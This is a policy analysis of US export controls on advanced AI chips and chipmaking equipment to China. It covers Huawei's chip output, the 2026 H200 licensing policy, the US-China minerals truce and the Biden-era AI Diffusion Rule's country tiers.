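The same round added controls on 24 types of chipmaking tool. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, report that BIS also put 140 organisations on the Entity List, mainly to limit China's production of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. The rule also clarified that a software key, the code that unlocks a program or renews its licence, is subject to the same controls as the program. Chip designers rely on American design software,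 so this gives Washington some control over copies already in China.

### How the rules reach factories abroad

Most advanced chips come from Taiwan and South Korea, and many of the machines that make them come from Japan and the Netherlands. BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to control these goods.

The December 2024 version for chipmaking equipment asks whether the machine is of a listed type and whether the seller knows, or has reason to know, that it is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. It then looks for a link to American technology, which can take any of three forms:

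1. The machine is the direct product of controlled American technology or software.
2. A factory made the machine using major equipment that is itself the product of American technology.
3. The machine contains a part, such as a chip, that came from a factory of this kind.

The third link greatly extends the rule. Suppose a South Korean company designs and builds a machine without American software or tools. The machine still needs a chip to control it, and a factory in Taiwan probably made that chip with at least one American tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security found American tools so common in chip factories that it tells exporters to presume any chip was made with one. Almost every modern machine contains a chip, so nearly any machine on the list could fall under the rule.

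A companion rule covers a wider range of equipment, but only when one of a group of named Chinese factories and their partners is involved. The group included 16 organisations when the rule began, according to slides from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

BIS largely exempts exports of chipmaking equipment from countries that have the legal power to restrict those exports themselves. The exemption covers Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, even though South Korea is a US treaty ally.

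The rule also depends on the foreign manufacturer knowing whom it is supplying. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and from September 2020 Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, could not legally make advanced chips for it. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon from TSMC. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had placed orders with TSMC. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials as saying that Huawei had obtained more than two million pieces of AI silicon in this way. If that is right, one failure of enforcement gave Huawei enough for about a million of its best AI chips. In January 2025 BIS told factories to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless a trusted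 company vouches for it.

### Why equipment controls work more slowly

A ban on chip sales affects the next shipment, but a ban on equipment takes longer to have an effect because factories can run the machines they already have for many years. Chinese companies also had time to stock up. According to SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 35 per cent in 2024, to $49.6 billion. Even the December 2024 rule allows machines already in Chinese warehouses to move to the factories that ordered them.

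The shortage becomes a problem when a company tries to expand a factory or make chips with finer features. The finest features require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns using very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to send one to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has managed without them by exposing each layer several times on older machines. This let it make a fairly advanced processor for a Huawei phone in 2023, but the extra steps raise costs and ruin more chips.

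Equipment controls may last longer than chip controls because the machines are harder to copy. An AI chip is out of date after a few years, and any country with good factories can try to make a substitute. An EUV machine combines mirrors, lasers and moving parts from many specialised suppliers, and ASML took decades to develop it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

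Longer-lasting controls also give China longer to adapt. Reuters reported in the same month that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described "substantial" evidence that China was funding its own toolmakers in response to the controls. The bureau wrote that the controls had been effective, but it gave no measure of their effect. It also wrote that Chinese companies were still buying equipment made abroad with American technology.

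### China's computing capacity and Huawei's chips

Nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips in the United States or China. In 2025 Epoch AI surveyed the large AI computing clusters it could identify and found about 75 per cent of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The survey covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese companies have grown more secretive. It also counts chips by location, so China's share excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

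Huawei is the most important Chinese supplier of AI chips. In September 2025 it published a plan for its Ascend series with enough detail to calculate the chips' TPP.

| Huawei chip | Stated speed (trillions of operations per second) | TPP | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 800 at 16 bits | 12,800 | On sale in 2025 |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 | 2026 |
| Ascend 960 | 2,000 at 8 bits | 16,000 | Late 2027 |
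| Ascend 970 | 4,000 at 8 bits | 32,000 | Late 2028 |

Under this plan, Huawei would match the H100 on TPP in late 2027, more than five years after Nvidia announced that chip. The 970 would still have a lower TPP than the B200, which Nvidia began selling around the end of 2024. Huawei's 2026 chip also has a lower TPP than the earlier 910C, probably in part because the 910C joins two pieces of silicon, many of them made by TSMC, and Huawei can no longer get more from TSMC. TPP doesn't include memory or connection speed, both of which Huawei has promised to improve in its new chips.

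Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that CloudMatrix delivered almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's best 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so power use is less of a problem than the number of chips each system needs.

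Estimates of Huawei's output vary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. Part of the difference may come from whether a count includes chips that Huawei assembled from stockpiled foreign silicon. The 600,000 chips planned for 2026 would have about the same total processing performance (TPP) as 213,000 B200s.

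Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips for that year would have about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, as Nvidia's chips improved faster. McGuire favours strict controls, but Huawei's own plan supports his view that the gap between the two companies' best chips will stay wide. His estimates also depend on how many chips Huawei can make, which is much less certain.

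Memory may limit Huawei's output more than processors do. SemiAnalysis expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce around two million HBM stacks in 2026. Each 910C chip needs eight, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips. Huawei could make more only by using memory stockpiled before the December 2024 rule or finding another source. If the forecast was roughly right, the memory control closed an important gap.

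Chinese developers often say that a shortage of computing power holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In December 2025 DeepSeek's technical paper on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American developers within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

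These statements are fairly good evidence, since admitting a weakness does little to help a company win customers. But developers can also use a chip shortage to excuse falling behind and to ask the state for support. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more relaxed, telling the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones but that linking chips in clusters and using better mathematics could make up the difference.

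Software is another obstacle. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, encouraged by officials, had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. It kept Huawei's chips for running the model. Z.ai announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image-generating model entirely on Huawei hardware, so training on Chinese chips is possible, at least for smaller models.

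### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Controls can also change how a country develops AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) suggests that chip restrictions made open-weight models more attractive in China. Developers who cannot count on American chips or services have more reason to use models they can run and adapt themselves.

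The study's main test uses GitHub, a website where programmers share code. To build on somebody else's project, a programmer makes a copy, called a fork. The study counts forks in the five weeks before and after four American measures: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export-control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

It compares the change in China with the change in the United States for projects related to large language models. It then subtracts the same difference for other projects, to remove anything that affected all Chinese programmers at the time. After the four measures, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American one. The Chinese increase amounts to only about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. The difference between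 the two groups was greatest around the export controls.

The weakest part of the design is how it identifies Chinese programmers. Jin and colleagues assign every fork made before 6 p.m. to China and every later one to the United States. But GitHub's public records use Universal Time, and on that clock the hours before 6 p.m. also include the whole working day in India, most of it in Europe, and the morning in New York, so the result may partly reflect the activity of programmers in other countries.

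The timing is also a problem. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within the five-week period after the last rule, and interest in a new Chinese model could have raised the number of forks by itself. The periods around the two 2022 measures also overlap by more than a week.

The study also finds that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers published more papers relative to American researchers on subjects such as compressing models and running them on small devices. You would expect this if chips were scarce. But the study measures the difference between the numbers of Chinese and American papers, which would also rise if Chinese researchers were publishing more about AI in general.

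Chinese open models also spread well beyond China. American and Chinese researchers mentioned them in papers at similar rates, and researchers at American companies also used them. But Chinese models rarely appear in American patents, while American models often do. Jin and colleagues think companies may be reluctant to name Chinese models in legal documents, so patents probably understate how much American businesses use them.

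Jin and colleagues describe an association and don't claim to have proved that the controls caused the shift. China promoted open development in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, long before the chip controls. Its companies also had commercial reasons to publish their models, since a free model can win users for a developer little known abroad. The paper makes it plausible that the controls strengthened an existing trend, but it cannot show by how much.

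### Bought time or a rival supply chain

Nobody can observe how China's AI would have developed without the controls, and too much else changed at the same time for a simple before-and-after comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule, and demand for AI chips then soared worldwide. China had been trying to build its own chip industry for decades, and had more reason to hurry after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019. Chinese developers also got around the controls with smuggled chips and rented computing power, so the controls' actual effect is a poor guide to what stricter enforcement would have achieved.

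Supporters say the controls have bought time, and a comparison with Nvidia's sales helps their case. Before the October 2023 rule, China and the other restricted places accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had kept buying even 15 per cent of Nvidia's growing output, they would have received about three times the computing power that McGuire thought Huawei could supply in 2025. The comparison is crude, because Chinese buyers were stocking up in 2023, and in 2025 they still had access to some H20s and to chips abroad. But it suggests that Chinese production had replaced only part of the computing power that the controls cut off.

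Efficient methods make the chip shortage less harmful to Chinese developers, but models such as DeepSeek's are not the proof that denial failed that some people take them to be. American developers can use the same methods, especially when Chinese companies publish them, and they have many more chips. A shortage may therefore encourage better engineering and still leave a country behind.

Critics say the controls have steered money to a rival supply chain. Before 2022 most Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with familiar software. Once they could no longer rely on getting them, they had to order from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which could use the money and experience to improve. After the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied in the 2023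 rule that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposes alone. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research that found technology restrictions appear to have encouraged Chinese companies to find domestic substitutes.

The disagreement is largely about what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei lacks customers, keeping Nvidia out helps it a great deal, because every sale Nvidia loses goes to a Chinese company. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, more Nvidia chips would add to China's total computing power without taking much business from Huawei. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the second case better, since memory and good silicon were in short supply and developers complained that they had too few chips. Extra demand can still help Huawei later by making it worthwhile for Chinese companies to build more factories.

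Both readings may be right at different times. The controls can hold China back for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s than it would otherwise have had. How long the American advantage lasts depends mainly on the equipment controls, because they determine how soon Chinese factories can make good chips in large numbers. This is why some people who want to sell China more chips still support strict limits on chipmaking equipment. They hope American chips will take customers from Huawei while it can't produce enough of its own.

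## Selling China some of the controlled chips

In 2025 President Trump began to let Nvidia sell China chips that his administration had been blocking, in return for a share of the revenue. The policy went furthest with the H200, which was more powerful than any chip BIS had let American companies sell to China since October 2023. By December 2026 few H200s had reached Chinese data centres, largely because the Chinese government restricted purchases by Chinese companies.

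### From the H20 to the H200

The United States first allowed sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. BIS had imposed a licence requirement on the chip in April 2025. Four months later, the White House announced that Nvidia and its American rival AMD could sell chips in China if the government took 15 per cent of the sales. The deal split Congress, where most members supported export controls on AI, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025).

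Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reports that Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15 per cent share would have been worth only about $7.5 million. Chinese media had reported that Beijing was telling state enterprises to avoid Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, blamed the product, telling reporters after he met Trump on 3 December 2025 that China would not accept weakened chips and that the United States should offer it "the most competitive chips we can".

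On 8 December Trump announced that he had told Xi Jinping the United States would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The government would take 25 per cent of the sales, and the same terms would apply to AMD's MI325X, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 is an H100 with faster memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's.

According to unnamed sources in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to fear that a complete ban was speeding up China's development of its own chips. They thought H200 sales could slow that work while Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remained unavailable to China. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026), the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

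The government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States for inspection. The government charges the tariff when they enter, and Nvidia then sends them on to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the administration introduced the tariff alongside its new licensing policy and used the same performance thresholds for both.

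### The January 2026 licensing policy

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse to license chips of this class for China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

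| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | How BIS reviews sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | About 8,000 | Presumes it will refuse |

BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products, since the MI325X is only about 80 units below the TPP limit. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which stops Nvidia from designing a new one to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

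An exporter that wants a case-by-case review has to meet a long list of conditions:

- **American supply.** The sale must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use at home.
- **End use.** The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, to weapons programmes or to organisations on the Entity List, and none of these may use the chips remotely.
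- **Remote customers.** If the buyer will rent out the chips' computing power, the exporter must name any intended customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must check samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

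BIS describes the volume cap as a number of chips in the introduction to the rule and as total TPP in the binding text. The two measures give the same limit for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP. The cap is half of all American sales since the chip's launch, so if American customers had bought a million H200s since 2024, Nvidia could export up to 500,000. The cap will grow slowly from now on because American buyers are moving to newer chips.

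The policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence if the chips would go to China directly from Taiwan, or to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. An exporter therefore has to bring the chips through the United States, where it pays the 25 per cent tariff, which the BIS rule does not mention.

The condition on trained models could be hard to apply in China. If a start-up rents H200s from a Chinese cloud company, trains a model on them and publishes it, people not named in the licence application will get the weights. BIS made no exception for open-weight models, which most leading Chinese developers release.

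Most of the other conditions protect American customers or keep the chips away from the Chinese military. None of them limits how capable a model a Chinese company may train.

### How many chips reached China

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000. The figures come from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

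The approvals were large compared with Chinese chip production. If all 879,000 chips had the H200's TPP, they would have about 80 per cent more computing power than the 600,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. That is a low estimate, because some of the approved chips were AMD's faster MI325X.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for about 31 per cent of the total. The Pentagon lists all four as companies that support China's military. Chris McGuire, the former official who estimated Huawei's output, called their share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had reviewed the security risk seriously. The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, because BIS uses its own definition of a military user.

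Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists some of the orders. Nvidia had approval to ship 75,000 chips each to Alibaba and Tencent and about as many to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. AMD had approval to ship 75,000 to the ride-hailing company DiDi and similar numbers to ByteDance and Tencent subsidiaries. The repeated figure suggests that officials allowed each supplier a fixed maximum per customer. The records listed all these orders as unshipped.

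By May 2026, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had started but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Sales then picked up, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the company did not publish a separate figure for the H200.

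Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. The $2.4 billion in sales can't include most of those 600,000, because an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars and the average price across all of them would be only $4,000.

Chinese regulators had been considering limits since December 2025, when they asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and for what. One option was to let companies import the chips only if they also bought Chinese ones. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that by mid-January David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was saying China was "rejecting" the H200. Nvidia confirmed in an August filing to American regulators that the Chinese government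 had restricted sales of some H200 products.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said, "Our guidance does not have any licenced Hopper data centre products included," according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

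Beijing's import limits are one likely cause. American politics may be another, since Huang had resigned five days earlier over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company accused of diverting chips. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied its board, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In early December, Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

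### The case for selling and the reply

Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips to China. China and Hong Kong supplied 26 per cent of its revenue in 2021 and less than 8 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it is "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

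The benefit to the United States is less clear. A 25 per cent share of that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would have given the government about $600 million, a tiny sum in the federal budget. Nvidia can also sell most of its chips elsewhere. When Washington restricted exports to foreign data centres with large Chinese customers in November 2026, the bank Jefferies estimated that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue the next year. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* reports Kress's answer that total revenue would not suffer because unmet demand was so high. If she is right, selling to China mostly changes who gets the chips.

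Huang mainly argues that a ban pushes China to improve its own chips, while Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep building on American technology. An opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, agrees that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market and calls this the strongest argument against a ban.

The evidence supports half of this argument. Chinese companies do want American chips, as suggested by their requests for 3.4 million of them, even if some buyers asked for more than they needed, and by DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after its training run on Huawei hardware failed. But the Chinese government has overruled these companies and kept most American chips out, apparently because it agrees with Huang that the chips would hold back China's own industry. Its import limits protect Huawei's home market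 whatever the United States decides to sell.

Opponents of the sales reply to Huang that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else, so every chip helps them now, while any effect on Huawei is distant and uncertain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that not selling chips to China was the right strategy. His company competes with Chinese laboratories, so he has a commercial interest too. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's lead, a narrower point that is compatible with selling H200s.

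Huawei's plans support the reply, since it doesn't expect to match the H200's TPP until late 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that as of December 2025 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, powered 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters, though Trump calls the H200 "semi-obsolete". Chinese executives also treat computing power as scarce. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November restrictions on foreign data centres set "everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

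Beijing turned away hundreds of thousands of good chips despite the scarcity of computing power, possibly because Chinese laboratories had better ones elsewhere. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that China had largely refused the H200 in order to develop its own chip industry. TechCrunch reported that leading laboratories had meanwhile found access to Blackwell chips outside China. Beijing could then protect Huawei with little immediate harm to its AI developers. The November restrictions may increase that harm, which would give Beijing more reason to let in the H200s held in Hong Kong.

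Huang also says the restrictions have not slowed China's progress in AI. Nobody can test that claim directly, but it weakens his case. If extra computing power makes so little difference, Chinese companies would have no strong reason to buy his chips.

### Minerals and the trade truce

A third argument for selling is that chips are useful in bargaining. China also has leverage, because it dominates the supply of several minerals that American factories need. In 2025 it produced about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite, 36 per cent of its mined antimony and 99 per cent of its primary gallium, which goes into power electronics and radio chips, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside motors, missiles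 and factory machines.

China has responded to American controls by restricting exports of these minerals. In December 2024, after the Biden administration restricted memory chips and more chipmaking equipment, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamonds to the United States. In April 2025, during the dispute over Trump's tariffs, it put seven rare earths under export controls.

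The clearest exchange began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. Until then, a listed company could buy through a subsidiary with a different name. If several listed firms together owned at least half of a company, the strictest owner's restrictions applied, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Ten days later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths and new ones on lithium battery technology.

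Trump and Xi settled the dispute in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China agreed to pause its new rare earth controls for a year, buy more American farm products and do more to stop fentanyl trafficking. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent and paused the Affiliates Rule and an investigation into Chinese shipbuilding. The US Trade Representative said the two leaders did not specifically discuss Blackwell chips (The Diplomat, 2025).

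China also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony that November, but exporters still needed a licence for each sale. Beijing could therefore slow or refuse individual shipments without formally breaking the truce, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) notes.

The two leaders met three more times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They set up a Board of Trade after the May meeting and agreed over the first two meetings on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run for two more months, to 10 January 2027. The leaders did not set a start date for the tariff cuts at the Shenzhen meeting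 on 19 November.

Both governments extended their suspensions in November 2026, though not all to the same date. This was the position in early December:

| Measure | Imposed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider controls on rare earths and battery technology | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
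| China's general licensing of these minerals | From 2023 | In force |
| China's ban on selling them to American military users | December 2024 | In force |

Both sides suspended their export controls without repealing them. BIS did not revise the Affiliates Rule, which will return automatically when the suspension expires unless the bureau acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, called China's new notice an extension and "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". The day after that notice, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity.

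China's leverage did not stop Washington from tightening chip controls. BIS announced the restrictions on foreign data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended the pause on its minerals ban. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in a report carried by NDTV that Beijing held back because Trump was "Xi's best option" and new controls on rare earths would destroy the truce.

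The threat may still have affected the timing and strength of American measures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites American media reports that Trump put off tougher chip limits before the summit. When reporters asked about the split among his officials, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

### What Washington wanted in return

Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, a control it had already issued, in exchange for Beijing suspending its rare earth controls, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes. The dates of the two suspensions match, and each side can restore its measure if the other does. Neither concession required China to change anything about its AI programmes.

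The H200 decision is harder to classify. It came less than six weeks after the truce, and Trump told Xi about it before announcing it, so he may have meant it partly as a goodwill gesture. But China made no public concession for the chips and then blocked most of them, which would be strange if Beijing had bargained for them. The 25 per cent tariff doesn't make the sale a deal with China either, since the American seller pays it to the American government.

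The policy was not acquiescence either, because Washington still denied China the Blackwell and Rubin chips, and inspected and licensed the sales it allowed. It comes closest to inducement. Washington offered Chinese companies good chips and hoped they would keep using American technology instead of Huawei's. The companies were willing, but Beijing was not, and the offer gave it no reason to give up a domestic chip industry it had wanted for decades. As of December 2026, the policy had failed as an inducement to China.

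Commercial motives probably also explain much of the decision, since the administration asked for a share of the revenue and Nvidia had lobbied for months. Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested a more troubling motive at a hearing on 3 December 2026, where she pointed to Huang's $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration and Nvidia's pledge of $25 million for the White House ballroom (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The gifts show that Nvidia had reason to seek favour, but they don't prove that it bought the decision. Officials also had a strategic argument for the sales, though events in China have since weakened it.

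Trump has suggested that the same approach could extend to better chips. He told Fox News from Shenzhen that he would allow Blackwell sales "in two years or three years", once American companies had something newer, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. His administration had never agreed to Nvidia's earlier requests to sell them. Releasing each generation as it ages would keep China behind, but the permitted level would rise with every new American chip. The limits on computers rose in a similar way in the 1990s, but this time officials would be releasing chips that they could still withhold.

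Congress may prevent this. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block licences for advanced chips much as it can block arms sales. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a later president would probably make the decision on Blackwell.

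## Chips on conditions for the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Washington asks more of the Gulf states in return for chips than it asked of Beijing for the H200, which was almost nothing. The Gulf states get advanced American chips and help from companies that know how to run them. In exchange, they promise to keep the chips out of Chinese hands and to invest large sums in the United States. Washington checks that they comply through licence conditions, reports from data centre operators, and inspections.

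The United Arab Emirates accepted a similar bargain over nuclear technology in 2009, when it gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing in a binding agreement in return for American help with civilian reactors. The AI bargain is looser, and none of its published terms limits how capable the Emirates' own models may become, such as the Falcon series from a government institute in Abu Dhabi.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

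American officials and analysts disagreed from the start about how widely to sell chips. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, groups their views into three strategies.

Supporters of control would sell the best chips only to a small group of close allies, which would leave out the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India. They expect AI to become very powerful within a few years, and they worry about who will have physical control of the machines. A host government could steal a model from a data centre on its soil, or seize the whole site, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also fear that a race among four or five countries would leave each less time for safety testing than a race between two.

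Supporters of diffusion want American technology to spread quickly. They tend to expect slower progress in AI, and they think customers rarely change suppliers once they have built on one company's products. If Washington refuses to sell, Chinese companies may win those customers first. Supporters point to commercial satellites, where American export controls may have helped foreign rivals grow.

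Leverage, the middle position, means using exports to extract concessions. It appeals to people who want other countries to adopt American security standards and to diplomats trying to win over states that deal with both Washington and Beijing.

The United States can use chips as leverage only if the buyer has no good alternative. Winter-Levy noted in December 2024 that China could not make enough advanced chips for itself and was unlikely to export many. Huawei's limited output since then suggests this was still broadly true in 2026, so the Gulf states had good reason to accept American terms. Their bargaining position will improve if Chinese factories catch up.

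### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration tried to set worldwide terms for access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) used export controls both to restrict access and as leverage over other countries. It sorted countries into three groups, usually called tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
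|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 places, including Japan, France, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| 2 | Most of the world, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Thailand and Poland | A national cap, with ways to exceed it |
| 3 | China, Russia and other places under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | BIS presumes it will refuse |

The Tier 2 cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the cap.

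Companies could also earn approval to build beyond the cap. An approved company from a Tier 1 country could install chips in much of the world without a separate licence for each shipment, but it could place no more than 25 per cent of its total computing power outside Tier 1, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. No single Tier 2 country could hold more than 7 per cent of the company's total. These limits would have kept most of the world's computing power in the United States and its closest partners, however fast the total grew.

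The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations required a licence. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone could already download them.

The caps would not have kept a Tier 2 country from training a large model. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed could complete 10^26 operations in about two months. The caps would have become more restrictive over time because the leading developers were moving to much larger clusters.

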